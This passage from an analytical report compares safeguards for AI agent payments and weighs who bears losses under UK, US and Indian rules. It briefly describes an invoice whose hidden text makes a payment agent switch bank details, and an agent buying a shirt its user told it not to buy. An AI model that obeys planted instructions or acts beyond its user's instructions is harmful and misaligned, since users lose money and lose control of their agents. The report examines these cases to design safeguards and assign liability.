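| Proof | signatures, cryptographic proofs, sealed hardware | it shows what ran, not whether that was the right thing to do |
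| Stake | a deposit the agent can lose | it can't stop a single catastrophe |
| Reputation | ratings from earlier partners | fake reviews, and cheating once the rating is high |
| Constraint | limits on what the agent can do | a more limited agent is less useful |

The case for relying on proof is that agents have no assets or legal standing of their own. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that nobody can take an agent to court. It therefore proposes that a program on a blockchain hold the payment and release it only when the worker submits a cryptographic proof that it did the job, so neither agent has to trust the other. Hua and colleagues assume instead that language models behave partly at random and no safeguard can rule out failure, so someone has to price the remaining risk and pay for it.

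Hu and Rong recommend a four-tier mixture of safeguards. Public searches and other read-only work can rely on claims and credentials. Small, reversible payments need signed instructions and a small deposit. Consequential actions need a proof or a vote of several validators, with deposits or insurance sized to the worst possible loss. Life-critical work also needs human approval. They summarise this as "start trustless, then relax". They base the recommendation on a reasoned comparison, not a test, and they give no dollar thresholds between tiers.

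The break-even calculation shows roughly when a proof is worth its price. On the $200 jobs, a proof that caught every violation would save the $1 check and the remaining 20 cents of undetected loss, so the operator should pay at most $1.20 for it. The $2 million jobs have the same average loss, but an operator should pay more if one such loss would bankrupt it.

Whether a proof is possible matters as much as its price. A program can prove that a payment went to an approved account, but not that a market report is accurate. A flaw in a widely used proof system would let violations through everywhere the system is used at the same time.

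Checking a sample of 18.5% of jobs deters workers who have more to lose than to gain, but it misses about 83% of accidental violations. That miss rate is tolerable if each violation costs $200, but not if it costs $2 million. It therefore seems best to sample the small jobs and, on the largest ones, to prove whatever can be specified and cap the exposure on the rest.

### Who bears the loss when an agent pays the wrong person

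The marketplace operator in these examples bears the buyer's loss. With real agent payments, it is often unclear who does.

RUSI describes a small British business whose agent settles invoices under £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays. UK law offers two ways to get the money back, and neither clearly applies. Banks must refund payments the customer did not authorise, but customers can consent in advance, so the bank can argue that the business authorised the payment when it set up the agent. Banks must also refund victims tricked into sending money, but the rules describe a customer being deceived, not the customer's software.

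The law in the United States is no clearer. According to a commentary for company lawyers on Mondaq, federal rules on consumer transfers, card network rules and commercial contracts may differ on what the customer authorised. In India, Lukka (2026), in *BFSI Summit*, reports the view of Amazon Pay's chief technology officer, which is not settled law. He would hold the customer responsible if their instructions lacked safeguards, and the regulated company behind the agent responsible if the agent went beyond clear instructions.

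People check only as much as their own losses justify, so verification budgets depend on who bears the losses. If the marketplace operator bore only $50 of each $200 loss, its break-even violation rate would be 2.2% instead of 0.56%. At a violation rate of 1%, it would then stop checking, even though full checking saves the operator and buyers a combined $8,000 a day.

Splitting the loss equally can be just as bad. If a bank and a buyer each bear $100, the break-even rate for each is 1.1%, so neither will check unless they share the cost of checking. An unclear rule has a similar effect, because a bank that expects to lose half its disputes will behave as if it bore half the loss.

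US negligence law could correct some of this. Trout and colleagues expect courts to weigh the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would have prevented, which is the same comparison as in the break-even rule. A court could therefore hold an operator liable for skipping a $1 check that would have saved $1.80 on average, even if most of that saving would have gone to other people.

Liability improves checking only if the party that pays can see the violation. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may know what an agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorised. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment service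 has a valid charge, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. A check by the bank or the shop has about zero probability of catching this violation, so making either of them pay would not lead to useful checks.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would not expressly require a record linking the instruction to the order and payment across companies. With such a link, the shop could have refused the order before charging for the shirt.
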